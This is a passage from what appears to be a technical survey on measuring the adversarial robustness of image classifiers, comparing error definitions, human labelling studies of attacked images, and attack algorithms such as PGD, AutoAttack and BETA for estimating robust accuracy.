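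To show how little a norm-ball result may cover, Gilmer and colleagues attacked the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, which was built to resist $\ell_\infty$ changes of up to 0.3. They reduced its accuracy to 0% by altering only the background, which left the digits readable. Another attack drew a line across the image at a random angle and typically needed about six tries to cause an error. People in industry seem to share the doubts. *Ares* (2022) attributes practitioners' lack of interest to an unmotivating threat model, and cites a survey in which organisations called the subject "futuristic".

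Defenders of the norm ball mostly accept that it is unrealistic and value it as a minimal test. Croce and colleagues call robustness to small $\ell_p$ changes necessary but not sufficient. Carlini and colleagues think a model that fails this test will almost certainly fail against more realistic threats too. This argument is sound when the realistic set contains the ball. Someone who uploads a banned picture to a social network controls every pixel, so they can exploit any error inside the ball. The argument is less convincing for the stop sign, because a vandal cannot adjust individual pixels in a car's camera, and for malware, because some points in the ball may not correspond to any working program. In those cases a model could fail the norm-ball test and still withstand the real attacker.

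The norm ball is also useful when there is no attacker. Carlini and colleagues consider a system that fails once in a billion cases. A million random tests have about a 0.1% chance of revealing the fault, whereas a deliberate search for the worst case may find it. Ian Goodfellow, a co-author of that paper, had intended small-norm perturbations as a toy problem that would be easy to score and whose solutions would carry over to harder problems. By 2018 the solutions had not carried over. Gilmer and colleagues, including Goodfellow, wrote that the best methods essentially optimised the norm-ball score itself and did not seem to help against other threats.

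Later results from Laidlaw and colleagues support the same conclusion. They tested networks on a 100-class subset of ImageNet against five kinds of attack, and counted an image as correct only if the network withstood all five. Adversarial training in an $\ell_\infty$ ball gave 0.5% accuracy, and training in an $\ell_2$ ball gave 12.3%. A network trained against perturbations in the LPIPS set reached 32.5%, although it had seen none of the five attacks in training.

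## Deciding what counts as a correct answer inside the ball

The formula for robust accuracy compares the model's answer at every point of the perturbation set with the label of the original input. This is appropriate only if the correct label is the same throughout the set. If an allowed change turned a cat into a recognisable dog, "dog" would count as an error and "cat" as correct. Researchers also use other rules, which can change a model's score considerably.

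### Three definitions of an error

Here $c(x)$ is the true label of any input $x$, altered or not, and $f(x')$ is the model's answer on the altered input $x'$. *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) sorts the definitions in use into three kinds, according to what $f(x')$ is compared with. *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2019) discusses two of the three under different names.

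| Rule | The adversary succeeds if some $x'\in U(x)$ has | Names in the literature |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction-change rule | $f(x')\neq f(x)$ | Prediction-change risk |
| Original-label rule | $f(x')\neq c(x)$ | Corrupted-instance or constant-in-the-ball risk |
| True-label rule | $f(x')\neq c(x')$ | Error-region or exact-in-the-ball risk |

The risk is the probability that the adversary succeeds on a random input, and the score is one minus the risk. Under the original-label rule, the score is robust accuracy as defined so far.

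Suppose inputs are numbers spread evenly between 0 and 10, and the true label is positive from 5 upwards. A classifier answers "positive" only from 7 upwards, and the adversary may move an input by up to 1.

- Under the prediction-change rule, the adversary succeeds between 6 and 8, where it can push an input across the classifier's threshold.
- Under the original-label rule, it succeeds between 5 and 8, because the classifier already gets every input between 5 and 7 wrong.
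- Under the true-label rule, it succeeds between 4 and 8. For instance, it can move 4.5 to 5.5, where the right answer has become "positive" and the classifier still answers "negative".

The table adds a perfect classifier and one that always answers "negative".

| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Prediction-change score | Original-label score | True-label score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive from 7 | 80% | 80% | 70% | 60% |
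| Positive from 5 (perfect) | 100% | 80% | 80% | 100% |
| Always negative | 50% | 100% | 50% | 40% |

The prediction-change rule ignores the labels, so a classifier that never changes its answer gets a perfect score. The risk under this rule equals the margin loss described earlier. If the ball contains the original input, the original-label rule counts the same failures plus any input that the model misclassifies before perturbation, so its score cannot exceed the prediction-change score. The true-label score can be higher or lower than either.

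The perfect classifier loses 20 points under the original-label rule because the adversary can reach inputs whose correct label is different. In some problems it can lose all its accuracy. Gourdeau and colleagues give the example of bit strings labelled by whether a certain group of bits contains an odd number of ones. Flipping any bit in the group changes the correct label, so if the adversary may flip one bit, the true function scores 0% under the original-label rule and 100% under the true-label rule. In the earlier example where the label flips every ε, switching to the true-label rule raises the accurate classifier's score from 0% to 100% and lowers the score of the one that always answers "positive" from 50% to 0%. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) notes that when the ball grows to cover the whole input space, a constant function is best under the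 original-label rule and the true function is best under the true-label rule.

Diochnos and colleagues show that the rules can also give very different values for how much an adversary has to change an input. They study functions of the form "positive if all of these bits are 1", with random bit strings as inputs. Suppose that the true function requires 4 bits and the learned function requires those 4 and 56 others. By their formula, the adversary has to flip 30 bits on average to change the model's prediction, which makes the model look very robust. But to make the model wrong, the adversary usually only has to switch on whichever of the 4 bits are off, about two on average, because the correct answer is then "positive" and the model still answers "negative".

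If the true label never changes inside the perturbation set, the original-label and true-label rules agree. If the model is also right on every unaltered input, the prediction-change rule gives the same score. Diochnos and colleagues prefer the true-label rule as the definition and treat the others as approximations to it. Evaluators mostly use the original-label rule because it needs only the labels they already have. The true-label rule needs a correct label for every altered input, and for photographs that means asking people to label them.

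### Attacked images that people also misread

In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) asked people to label attacked images. Their best CIFAR-10 model correctly classified 93.68% of clean images and 73.71% under AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks, at the customary radius of 8/255. The attack succeeded on the remaining 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three members of the research team and GPT-4, a language model that can also read images, labelled the attacked version of each of these images and rated their confidence as low or high. The three people then labelled the originals.

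The researchers called an attacked image valid if at least two of the four labellers gave the original label, or if one labeller gave it with high confidence. They wanted to avoid crediting lucky guesses, which were common when labellers were unsure. By this standard, 1,902 images were valid and 727 were not. For 39% of the invalid images, most labellers made the same mistake as the model. The researchers describe these as clear pictures of the wrong class. The other invalid images showed no recognisable object of the right class.

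Dropping the 727 images raises the model's score to 7,371 out of 9,273, or 79.49%. This is probably slightly too high, because AutoAttack supplies only one altered image per test example. If people cannot read that image, the ball may still contain another that they read correctly and the model gets wrong. Checking for such images would require a new attack that avoids invalid ones. The list of invalid images also applies only to this model, because an attack on a different model produces different images.

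The paper also gives an average human accuracy of 90.46%, close to the ceiling that its scaling laws predict for models. This figure assumes that people would correctly label all 7,371 images that the model got right, which nobody checked. It also isn't a robust accuracy for humans, because the attack targeted the model. Some of the human errors have nothing to do with the attack. People averaged about 64% on the 2,629 attacked images, roughly 25% below their accuracy on the originals, so they must have mislabeled at least a tenth of the originals too. CIFAR-10 images are tiny, and these were presumably among the harder ones.

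The count of 727 is a rough estimate because it relies on only three people, all from the team. Still, it seems fairly certain that labels sometimes change at 8/255, and the problem may grow as models improve. A robust network ignores faint noise, so a successful attack may have to add features of another class. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026), pictures of boats that an adversarially trained network classified as cars had gained parts that looked like wheels. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier work on ImageNet in which images made by attacking a robust network fooled people more easily.

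Still, changed labels cannot explain every low score. In *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, Fort (2025) defends a model that combines predictions from several resolutions of the same image. He showed a lecture audience two attacked images, both within 8/255 of the originals, with a short list of possible labels. Most people agreed with the model, which labelled the attacked house a road and the attacked sea a mountain. This is weak evidence because it rests on two images and a restricted choice of answers. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) attacked a version of the same defence and reduced its accuracy to 11% on CIFAR-10 and 14% on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. Some of their perturbations resembled the new class, but others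 did not.

### When keeping the old answer is the mistake

The original-label rule can also make a model look better than it is, because it still accepts the original label when the perturbation has changed the true one. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) studied such cases in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. In these invariance-based adversarial examples, an altered input $x'$ within the ball has a different true label from $x$ ($c(x')\neq c(x)$), but the model gives the same answer ($f(x')=f(x)$).

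The researchers made these examples from MNIST digits. For each original, they searched for the most similar image of a different digit, allowing small rotations and shifts, and then moved the original as far towards it as the radius permitted. One researcher also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor. Forty people labelled the altered images, mixed with ordinary digits. An alteration succeeded if at least 70% of the labellers agreed on a new label.

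| Allowed change | Automated method | By hand |
|---|---|---|
| $\ell_\infty$, radius 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| $\ell_\infty$, radius 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

Another attack succeeded on 55% of images, changing only about 26 pixels on average in those images. These results confirm that distances between recorded images are a poor guide to where labels change. People saw a new digit in some images after a change of 0.3, less than half the smallest distance between training images of different digits.

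Tramèr and colleagues then tested a network whose developers had proved that, for 87% of test images, it gives the original label everywhere within 0.4 of the image. On the 100 automated examples at that radius, the network gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people on only 63%. It agreed with people on 12% of the handmade examples. The proof is correct, but it only covers agreement with the original label, which is often wrong for images changed this much.

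Other robust models had the same problem. Among the automatically generated examples at radius 0.4 that changed people's answers, an undefended network matched the new answers on 51%. The Binary-ABS model, which had a reported robust accuracy of 60% at that radius, matched them on 8%. In further tests, networks matched people's answers less often when they were adversarially trained with larger perturbations.

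Choosing a better radius solves only part of the problem. Tramèr and colleagues show an ImageNet photograph of a goldfinch in which an $\ell_2$ change of 19 replaces the bird with a pineapple, while random noise of the same size is imperceptible. A model that answers "goldfinch" throughout a ball of that size is wrong about the pineapple. With a smaller ball, the model is not required to ignore the noise. A distance measure that always placed images with the same label closer together than images with different labels would remove this conflict. But such a measure could be used to classify any image by its nearest labelled example, so constructing it is as hard as solving the classification problem.

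*A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) studies large perturbations that leave the model's answer unchanged, and calls it an open question whether robustness to small perturbations helps against them.

### Keeping attacks to valid inputs

An evaluator can keep the original-label rule and remove altered inputs whose label has changed. In *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022) divide the ball into images that a person would label as before and images that a person would label differently. Ideally, a model keeps its answer on the first group and gives the new label on the second. No particular answer is required for images that people cannot label. For CIFAR-10, they assumed that some images at 16/255 lose their original label and that every image within 8/255 keeps it. The later labelling study contradicts the second assumption.

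Asking people about every image was too expensive, so one study tested models at 16/255 with random-search attacks. Attacks that follow a robust model's gradient tend to produce images of another class, while random search tends not to. One adversarially trained network kept 28% accuracy against a random-search attack at this radius and 19% against a gradient-based one. The gap is hard to interpret because some of the extra failures may be images whose label had changed, and others may be genuine errors that random search missed.

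For training, they subtracted a multiple of the LPIPS distance from the loss that the attack maximises:

$$\max_{x'\in U(x)}\ L(f(x'),y)-\lambda\,\mathrm{LPIPS}(x,x').$$

The LPIPS penalty steers the attack away from images that look different from the original. LPIPS could distinguish label-preserving images from label-changing ones when it used an adversarially trained network, but not when it used the network from earlier work.

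Human checks are hard to avoid for attacks with no norm limit. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) counts an altered image as an adversarial example only if people's most common label stays the same, the model's answer differs from that label, and people do not rate the image as noticeably more modified than real photographs. In the study, 346 participants rated images from six attacks that recolour images or redraw them with an image generator. All six attacks failed the last condition. The participants rated how real each image looked but did not label it, so the ratings do not show how often the attacks changed the correct answer.

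Outside images, an altered input can be invalid because nothing like it could exist. *Constrained Network Adversarial Attacks* (2025) checked attacks on network traffic classifiers against the rules that real traffic obeys, and found that up to 80.3% of the adversarial examples broke them. Enforcing the rules cut the measured vulnerability by between 52% and almost 100% for most attacks. Such examples do not belong in the perturbation set, so including them is a fault in the threat model rather than a labeling problem. The effect on the score is similar, though, because the model looks weaker than it is.

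### Models that may abstain

Some classifiers can decline to answer, and the evaluator has to decide whether that counts as an error. The earlier linear classifier with five test points could abstain whenever its score is within 1 of zero. At ε = 0.5 the adversary could still lower each signed margin by 1.5, but it would have to push the margin below −1 to get a wrong answer.

| When abstaining counts as an error | Examples scored as correct | Score |
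|---|---|---|
| Always | D | 1/5 |
| Only on the unaltered input | B, C, D | 3/5 |
| Never | A, B, C, D | 4/5 |

Without the option to abstain, the score was 2/5. If abstaining never counts as an error, a model can score 100% by always abstaining. Counting abstention as an error only on the unaltered input prevents this, and it suits systems that can pass a suspicious input to a person. The model then fails if $f(x)\neq y$ or if $f(x')$ is neither $y$ nor "abstain" for some $x'\in U(x)$. A model could still exploit this rule by abstaining on every image that differs slightly from a clean one, so the evaluator should also report how often the model abstains after harmless alterations such as ordinary compression. If an adversary gains by stopping the system from answering, abstaining should always count as an error. But abstaining is arguably the right answer for an attacked image in which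 people see no clear object.

### Object detection

An object detector draws boxes around the objects in an image and gives each box a label and a confidence. A box counts as correct if its label is right and it overlaps enough with the true box. To compute mean average precision (mAP), the evaluator ranks each class's boxes by confidence and, moving down the ranking, tracks the share of boxes that are correct (precision) and the share of true objects found (recall). The evaluator then averages precision over recall for each class, and averages the results across classes. HEART's *Evaluation Metrics*, part of the documentation for a model-testing library, recommends measuring mAP on clean images and again under attack. It also suggests counting invented objects, missed objects and wrong labels separately, since two attacks can lower mAP equally but do very different harm.

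The worst case is harder to find for an object detector than for a classifier, because mAP ranks boxes from all images together. A false box with high confidence in one image lowers the precision for objects in the others. The most damaging change to an image therefore depends on how the adversary changes the others. Attacking images one at a time is enough for a classifier, but for a detector it gives only an upper bound on the worst-case mAP.

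HEART also separates "robust" performance, measured on all samples, from "adversarial" performance, measured only on samples that the model got right before the attack. For the five-point classifier without abstention, these are 2/5 and 2/4. Multiplying a classifier's adversarial figure by its clean accuracy gives the robust figure.

### Predicting a number

In regression, where a model predicts a number, evaluators measure the size of the error. The outcome $y$ usually contains chance variation that no model could predict, so $y=m(x)+\xi$, where $m(x)$ is the average outcome for inputs like $x$ and $\xi$ is noise. The evaluator then has to decide whether the adversary knows $y$ before moving the input. Peng and Yang (2025), in *Adversarial learning for nonparametric regression*, assume that it does not, because the outcome often lies in the future, and compare the prediction with $m(x)$.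 Others let the adversary see $y$:

$$\mathbb{E}\max_{x'\in U(x)}|f(x')-m(x)|\qquad\text{or}\qquad \mathbb{E}\max_{x'\in U(x)}|f(x')-y|.$$

Suppose the average outcome $m(x)$ is 10, the actual outcome $y$ is 12, and the adversary can push the prediction anywhere from 8 to 13. An adversary who knows only the average chooses 13, for an error of 3 against the average. One who knows the outcome chooses 8, for an error of 4 against the outcome. Peng and Yang show that letting the adversary see the outcome raises the expected error by at most the average size of the noise, $\mathbb{E}|\xi|$. From test data, evaluators can compute only the error against $y$, because $m(x)$ is unknown.

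Both versions use the target of the original input, as the original-label rule does. That makes sense if the adversary tampers with a sensor reading, since the real quantity stays the same. If the adversary changes the object itself, the right answer may move too. Campi, Carè and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis and Design Against Adversarial Actions*, allow for this. Their model predicts a band of values, $w\cdot x+b$ plus or minus $\gamma$, and the perturbation set contains pairs of an altered input and an altered outcome. The model errs if any pair falls outside the band. When the adversary can move the input by up to ε and the outcome independently by up to η, the model is right exactly when

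$$|y-w\cdot x-b|+\varepsilon\|w\|^*+\eta\le\gamma,$$

where $\|w\|^*$ is the dual norm from the linear classifier. A wide enough band satisfies this for almost any data, so a low error rate means little unless the evaluator also reports $\gamma$.

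## Estimating robust accuracy by attacking the model

Once an evaluator has fixed the perturbation set and the rule for a correct answer, robust accuracy is a definite number, but nobody can compute it by trying every allowed input. In a stored CIFAR-10 image, a radius of 8/255 lets each of the 3072 values take up to 17 brightness levels, so the ball contains up to

$$17^{3072}\approx 10^{3780}$$

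images. Checking only the corners, where every value has moved by the full 8 levels, would still take about $10^{925}$ runs of the model. Since neural networks generally have no formula for the worst point, evaluators use attacks, algorithms that try some hundreds or thousands of promising inputs.

If an attack finds an allowed input that the model gets wrong, the test example has failed, and no further testing can change that. If it finds none, either the ball contains no such input or the attack missed it. Write $A(x)$ for the input that the attack returns. As long as $A(x)$ always lies in the perturbation set,

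$$1-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[f(A(x_i))\neq y_i]\ \ge\ \text{robust accuracy}.$$

A model's accuracy under any attack is an upper bound on its empirical robust accuracy, which is its robust accuracy on the test set. The lowest such bound is the best estimate. A developer who tests a model with a weak attack gets a better-looking score.

### Projected gradient descent

Most attacks on neural networks follow the gradient of a loss. For an image, the gradient has one entry per value in the image, giving the rate at which the loss rises as that value rises. Software computes the gradient with a forward pass through the network, from the input to the loss, and a backward pass from the loss to the input. The standard method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry and colleagues used for both training and testing. (PGD descends the negative of the loss, so the loss itself goes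 up.) In an $\ell_\infty$ ball, PGD works as follows.

1. Start at a random point in the ball.
2. Compute the gradient. Raise each value by a fixed step α if its gradient entry is positive, and lower it by α if the entry is negative.
3. Project the result onto the allowed set: bring any value that is more than ε from the original back to that limit, and any value outside the valid range back to 0 or 1.
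4. Run the model on the new image. If the answer is wrong, stop. Otherwise go back to step 2, up to a set number of times.
5. If the run ends without an error, restart from another random point, as often as the computing budget allows.

In symbols, one step is

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_{U(x)}\big(x^t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(f(x^t),y))\big),$$

where $\Pi_{U(x)}$ is the projection. The table follows three values of one image through a single step. It uses brightness levels, with a radius of 8 and a step of 2, as Mądry and colleagues did for CIFAR-10.

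| | Value 1 | Value 2 | Value 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original image | 100 | 3 | 250 |
| Current point | 107 | 1 | 249 |
| Gradient entry | +0.40 | −0.90 | −0.02 |
| After the step | 109 | −1 | 247 |
| Allowed range | 92 to 108 | 0 to 11 | 242 to 255 |
| After projection | 108 | 0 | 247 |

The radius stops the first value at 108, and the valid range stops the second at 0. The third value moves the full two levels, although the loss barely depends on it, because the step uses only the sign of the gradient. The same reasoning applies to the linear classifier's worst case. In an $\ell_2$ ball, the attack instead moves along the gradient, scaled to a fixed length, and shortens the total perturbation if its length exceeds ε.

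Step 4 checks the model's answer every time because a later change to the input can make a wrong answer correct again. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues report in *Evaluating the Evaluators* that many software libraries return only the last perturbation from a run, even if an earlier one was better.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), an older attack, takes a single step of size ε from the original image. It finds the exact worst point for a linear classifier, but a network's gradient changes along the way. Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, trained a CIFAR-10 network on FGSM examples and tested the final version with several attacks. Its accuracy was 94% under FGSM, which is higher than its clean accuracy of 75%, and 1.5% under PGD with ten steps. Mądry and colleagues had seen similar behaviour, and explained that FGSM produces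 such a narrow range of perturbations that a network can learn to recognise them. An evaluator should always count the unaltered image as one of the inputs tried, so that the score cannot exceed clean accuracy.

If an attack keeps every error it finds, adding steps or restarts can't make it weaker. The MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues retained the following accuracy under attack.

| Steps per run | One run | 20 runs |
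|---|---|---|
| 40 | 93.2% | 90.4% |
| 100 | 91.8% | 89.3% |

Such a table does not show where the decline would end. The loss of a neural network has many local maxima within the ball, points where every small move lowers the loss, and PGD can stop at any of them. To see how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points for each of several images. The runs ended at maxima that were far apart but had nearly equal losses. They conjectured that no attack based on the gradient of the loss would do much better than PGD, though they conceded that isolated, much higher maxima could exist. However, they compared cross-entropy losses, and a high cross-entropy does not necessarily mean that the model's answer is wrong.

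### The loss that the attack maximises

Attacks cannot follow the gradient of the 0-1 loss, because it is zero everywhere except at the decision boundary, where it does not exist, so they need a substitute loss that rises gradually.

A classifier with $K$ classes computes a score $z_i$ for each class, called a logit, and answers with the highest. It converts logits into probabilities by $p_i=e^{z_i}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$, and the cross-entropy is $-\log p_y$, where $y$ is the correct class. Cross-entropy depends only on the probability of the correct class, but whether the answer is wrong also depends on how the rest of the probability is divided. An example from Robey and colleagues shows the consequence. With ten classes and the first one correct, suppose that the ball contains two images with these outputs:

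| | Correct class | Second class | Each of the other eight | Answer | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image A | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.10 | Right | 2.21 |
| Image B | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0 | Wrong | 0.71 |

An attack that maximises cross-entropy selects A, which the model classifies correctly, over B, which it misclassifies, and so misses the adversarial example. With ten classes, a prediction is certainly right if its cross-entropy is below $\ln 2\approx0.69$ and certainly wrong if it is above $\ln 10\approx2.30$, but it can be either in between. With two classes, both thresholds are $\ln 2$, so the problem disappears.

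Robey and colleagues trace the problem to the use of cross-entropy as an upper bound on the error. Suitably scaled, cross-entropy is never smaller than the 0-1 loss, so a developer who minimizes it also limits the error. But an attacker who maximizes it is not guaranteed to increase the error.

Cross-entropy can also leave the attack without a direction. Its gradient is

$$\nabla_x L=(p_y-1)\nabla_x z_y+\sum_{i\neq y}p_i\nabla_x z_i.$$

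When the model is very confident, $p_y$ is close to 1 and the other probabilities are close to 0, so every term is tiny. For example, the logits (5, 3, 0), with the first class correct, give $p_y\approx0.88$. Multiplying all the logits by 100 doesn't change the model's answers, but it lowers the probability of the second class to about $10^{-87}$. In 32-bit arithmetic that rounds to zero, so the gradient becomes zero and PGD's steps no longer change the input.

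Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found that almost every entry of the cross-entropy gradient was zero in a CIFAR-10 model from Atzmon and colleagues. PGD had hardly any effect on the model until they divided its logits by a constant. In their main tests, the model's accuracy was 81.3% on clean images, 79.7% under a cross-entropy attack, and 41.2% under an attack with a different loss.

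One alternative is the margin loss, the highest wrong logit minus the correct one:

$$\max_{i\neq y}z_i-z_y.$$

Apart from ties, it is positive exactly when the answer is wrong. It equals −0.10 for image A and +0.04 for image B, so an attack that maximises it prefers B. Its size still depends on the scale of the logits, and Croce and Hein note that extreme scaling could in principle disable it too. They therefore divide by another difference of logits, which gives the difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss:

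$$\mathrm{DLR}=-\frac{z_y-\max_{i\neq y}z_i}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}},$$

where $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest logits. For the logits (5, 3, 0) the DLR loss is −2/5, and it is still −2/5 after multiplication by 100, whereas the margin loss goes from −2 to −200. The DLR loss lies between −1 and 0 while the answer is right, and it needs at least three classes.

A problem with the margin loss is that the highest-scoring wrong class can change from step to step and send the search in a new direction. The Best Targeted Attack (BETA) of Robey and colleagues avoids this by searching the ball separately for each wrong class $j$, looking for the point that maximises $z_j-z_y$. It then keeps the point with the largest value. They proved that if this value is positive, the point is an adversarial example, and that otherwise the ball contains none. The second conclusion requires every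 search to find the true maximum, which gradient steps on a neural network cannot guarantee. BETA therefore removes the error caused by a misleading loss, but it can still miss adversarial examples when a search stops at a local maximum.

Searching for a perturbation for each wrong class also takes more computation. Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, acknowledges this as a drawback for training, since BETA computes one perturbation per wrong class and discards all but one. That means nine perturbations per image on CIFAR-10 and 999 on ImageNet.

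### AutoAttack

By 2020 many published defences had proved much weaker than their developers reported. Croce and Hein blamed evaluations that relied on PGD alone, with a badly chosen step size and the cross-entropy loss. They designed AutoAttack to run without tuning for each model.

The core of AutoAttack is Auto-PGD (APGD), a version of PGD that sets its own step size. The first step has size 2ε, large enough to cross the whole ball. At fixed checkpoints, the attack halves the step size if fewer than 75% of recent steps raised the loss, or if neither the step size nor the best loss has changed since the previous checkpoint. After halving, it continues from the best point found so far. In a run of 100 steps, the checkpoints fall at steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. They get closer together, so the search explores widely at first and then concentrates on one region. APGD also adds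 momentum, which carries part of the previous move into the next.

Croce and Hein compared it with PGD on 43 models trained for $\ell_\infty$ robustness. The table gives average accuracy under attack, so lower figures mean a stronger attack. The PGD column uses momentum and a step of ε/4, the fixed setting that most often did best.

| Loss | PGD | APGD |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 54.8% | 54.0% |
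| Margin | 50.4% | 49.5% |
| DLR | 50.5% | 48.5% |

Changing the loss lowered average measured robust accuracy by four to five points, and changing the step rule lowered it by one or two. The margin and DLR losses differed little on average, but on individual models the margin loss did up to 21 points worse than the DLR loss and at most 5 points better.

AutoAttack combines four attacks.

| Attack | Method | Effort per image |
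|---|---|---|
| APGD, cross-entropy | Follows the gradient towards any wrong answer | One run of 100 steps |
| APGD, targeted DLR | Follows the gradient towards one chosen wrong class at a time | Nine classes, 100 steps each |
| FAB, targeted | Looks for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong class | Nine classes, 100 steps each |
| Square Attack | Tries random changes and keeps those that help, using the model's scores but no gradients | 5,000 queries |

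The nine target classes are the incorrect classes that the model scores highest on the original image. CIFAR-10 has only nine incorrect classes for each image, so all of them are targeted. Square Attack is included for models whose gradients are misleading, because the other three attacks rely on gradients.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers. Of the 49 models without a random component, 48 scored lower than their developers had reported, 13 of them by more than 10 points and 8 by more than 30. One MNIST defence fell from 64% to 0%. The exception scored 0.03 points higher, and its developers had attacked it with 180 restarts of 200 steps each. The best CIFAR-10 model in the study kept 59.5% accuracy at a radius of 8/255, and a 2024 model by Bartoldson and colleagues has since reached 73.7%. The study's lasting effect was that RobustBench adopted AutoAttack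 as its standard test. Croce and Hein proposed it as a minimum test and did not claim that it was the strongest possible attack.

The study also qualifies the conjecture that PGD is about as good as any gradient attack. On a CIFAR-10 network trained by Mądry and colleagues, accuracy was 44.8% under APGD with cross-entropy and 44.0% under all four attacks together, so the conjecture was nearly right. On another model, accuracy was 89.5% under the cross-entropy attack and 0% under the attack with the targeted DLR loss. Both attacks use gradients and differ only in their loss and choice of targets.

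BETA does almost as well as AutoAttack with far less computation. On nine CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench, 30 steps of BETA gave robust accuracies 0.03 to 0.17 points above AutoAttack's. Targeted APGD, also with 30 steps, matched BETA on one model and was slightly stronger on the other eight. BETA's advantage therefore seems to come more from targeting each wrong class in turn, which both attacks do, than from its objective.

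### Combining attacks point by point

Attacks with similar scores may succeed on different images. An adversary can try them all, so a test example counts as correct only if the model classifies it correctly under every attack. Suppose a model classifies 90 of 100 clean images correctly. Attack A leaves 60 of them correct and attack B leaves 58.

| Outcome | Images |
|---|---|
| Wrong before any attack | 10 |
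| Only A succeeds | 6 |
| Only B succeeds | 8 |
| Both succeed | 24 |
| Survives both | 52 |

The score is 52%. Reporting 58%, the lower of the two separate scores, would overstate robustness by six points, and reporting their average, 59%, would overstate it by seven. Evaluators have to record the result for each image because the combined score cannot be worked out from the separate ones. With the same separate scores, only 28 images would survive both attacks if the attacks succeeded on entirely different images, and 58 would survive if A succeeded only where B did.

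Croce and Hein report that, on a CIFAR-10 defence by Xiao and colleagues, the targeted DLR attack reduced accuracy to 32.3% and Square Attack reduced it to 20.4%. Combining both with the cross-entropy and FAB attacks reduced it to 18.5%, although FAB had no effect on this model. Combining attacks rarely helps this much. On the strongest CIFAR-10 model in the study, the combination reduced accuracy by only 0.01 points more than the best single attack. On most models, the extra attacks are a safeguard in case one attack fails.

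The rule also saves computing time, because an image needs no further attacks once one has succeeded. Robust models therefore take more computation to test than weak ones. Scionis and colleagues counted the queries AutoAttack makes, treating each forward or backward pass as one query. At the usual radii, the count ranged from fewer than 200 per image for models with almost no robustness to 7,566 for the most robust.

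A model that adds random noise to its computations may classify the same image differently from one run to the next, so it is unclear what surviving every attack means. For such models, Croce and Hein averaged 20 gradients at each attack step and scored each image by the attack that did better on average over five runs. Taking the worst of many runs would have counted errors caused by the noise alone.

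### Searching for the nearest error

The attacks described so far, apart from FAB, work at a fixed radius. A minimum-distance attack looks for the smallest perturbation that makes the model wrong:

$$\min_\delta \|\delta\|\quad\text{subject to}\quad f(x+\delta)\neq y,\ \ x+\delta\in[0,1]^d.$$

Robust accuracy at radius ε is then the share of test examples whose minimum distance exceeds ε. For the five-point linear classifier, the $\ell_\infty$ minimum distance is the signed margin divided by 3, or zero if the classifier already gets the example wrong.

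| Example | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum distance | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0 |

These five numbers reproduce the earlier scores at ε = 0.5 and ε = 0.7 and also give the score at every other radius. One search per example therefore yields the whole robustness curve, which plots robust accuracy against the radius.

On a neural network, the attack returns a distance at least as large as the true one, so the curve is again an upper bound. An overestimated distance affects the score only at radii between the true distance and the estimate. For example, B's true distance is 0.40, so if an attack found an error for B only at 0.55, the score would be too high at radii from 0.40 up to 0.55.

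FAB looks for a small perturbation by approximating the boundary between two classes as a flat surface and moving towards it. It can also restart from random points near the original input. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) places these points half as far from the original input as the best adversarial example found so far, which keeps the search where an improvement is possible. Within AutoAttack, FAB succeeds if the perturbation it finds is no larger than ε.

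Other methods adjust the radius during the run. Scionis and colleagues' version of APGD first estimates the distance to the boundary by treating the model as linear, then shrinks the radius after each success and enlarges it after each failure. For a linear classifier, the first estimate is exact, so it gives example A's true distance of 0.9/3 = 0.3.

A fixed-radius attack can stop at the first error it finds, whereas a minimum-distance attack has to keep searching for a closer one. An evaluator who needs robust accuracy at only one radius may therefore prefer the fixed-radius attack, but would have to repeat it at each radius to plot a curve.

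### Stronger and cheaper attacks since AutoAttack

AutoAttack is slow on the models that matter most. On a single NVIDIA V100 processor, it needs about 115 and 177 hours for the two models that led the CIFAR-10 ranking when Pan, Wu and colleagues, in *Efficient Robustness Evaluation via Constraint Relaxation*, presented a faster alternative at a 2025 conference. Their attack lets the search leave the ball for a while. A PGD run first identifies the most promising wrong classes. For each of these, the attack takes up to 150 steps, and halves the step size every 30. With ε equal to 8 brightness levels, the first 30 steps go as follows:

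- For ten steps, the step size is 4 and the search may go up to 12 levels from the original.
- For the next ten, the limit is back at 8.
- For one step it drops to 4, which pulls the search towards the original image.
- For the remaining nine, it is 8 again.

The next 30 steps use a step size of 2 and limits of 10, 8, 6 and 8. After every step, the attack moves a copy of the current image back into the true ball and tests the model on that copy, so every adversarial example it reports is valid. Searching outside the ball is meant to help the attack escape local maxima.

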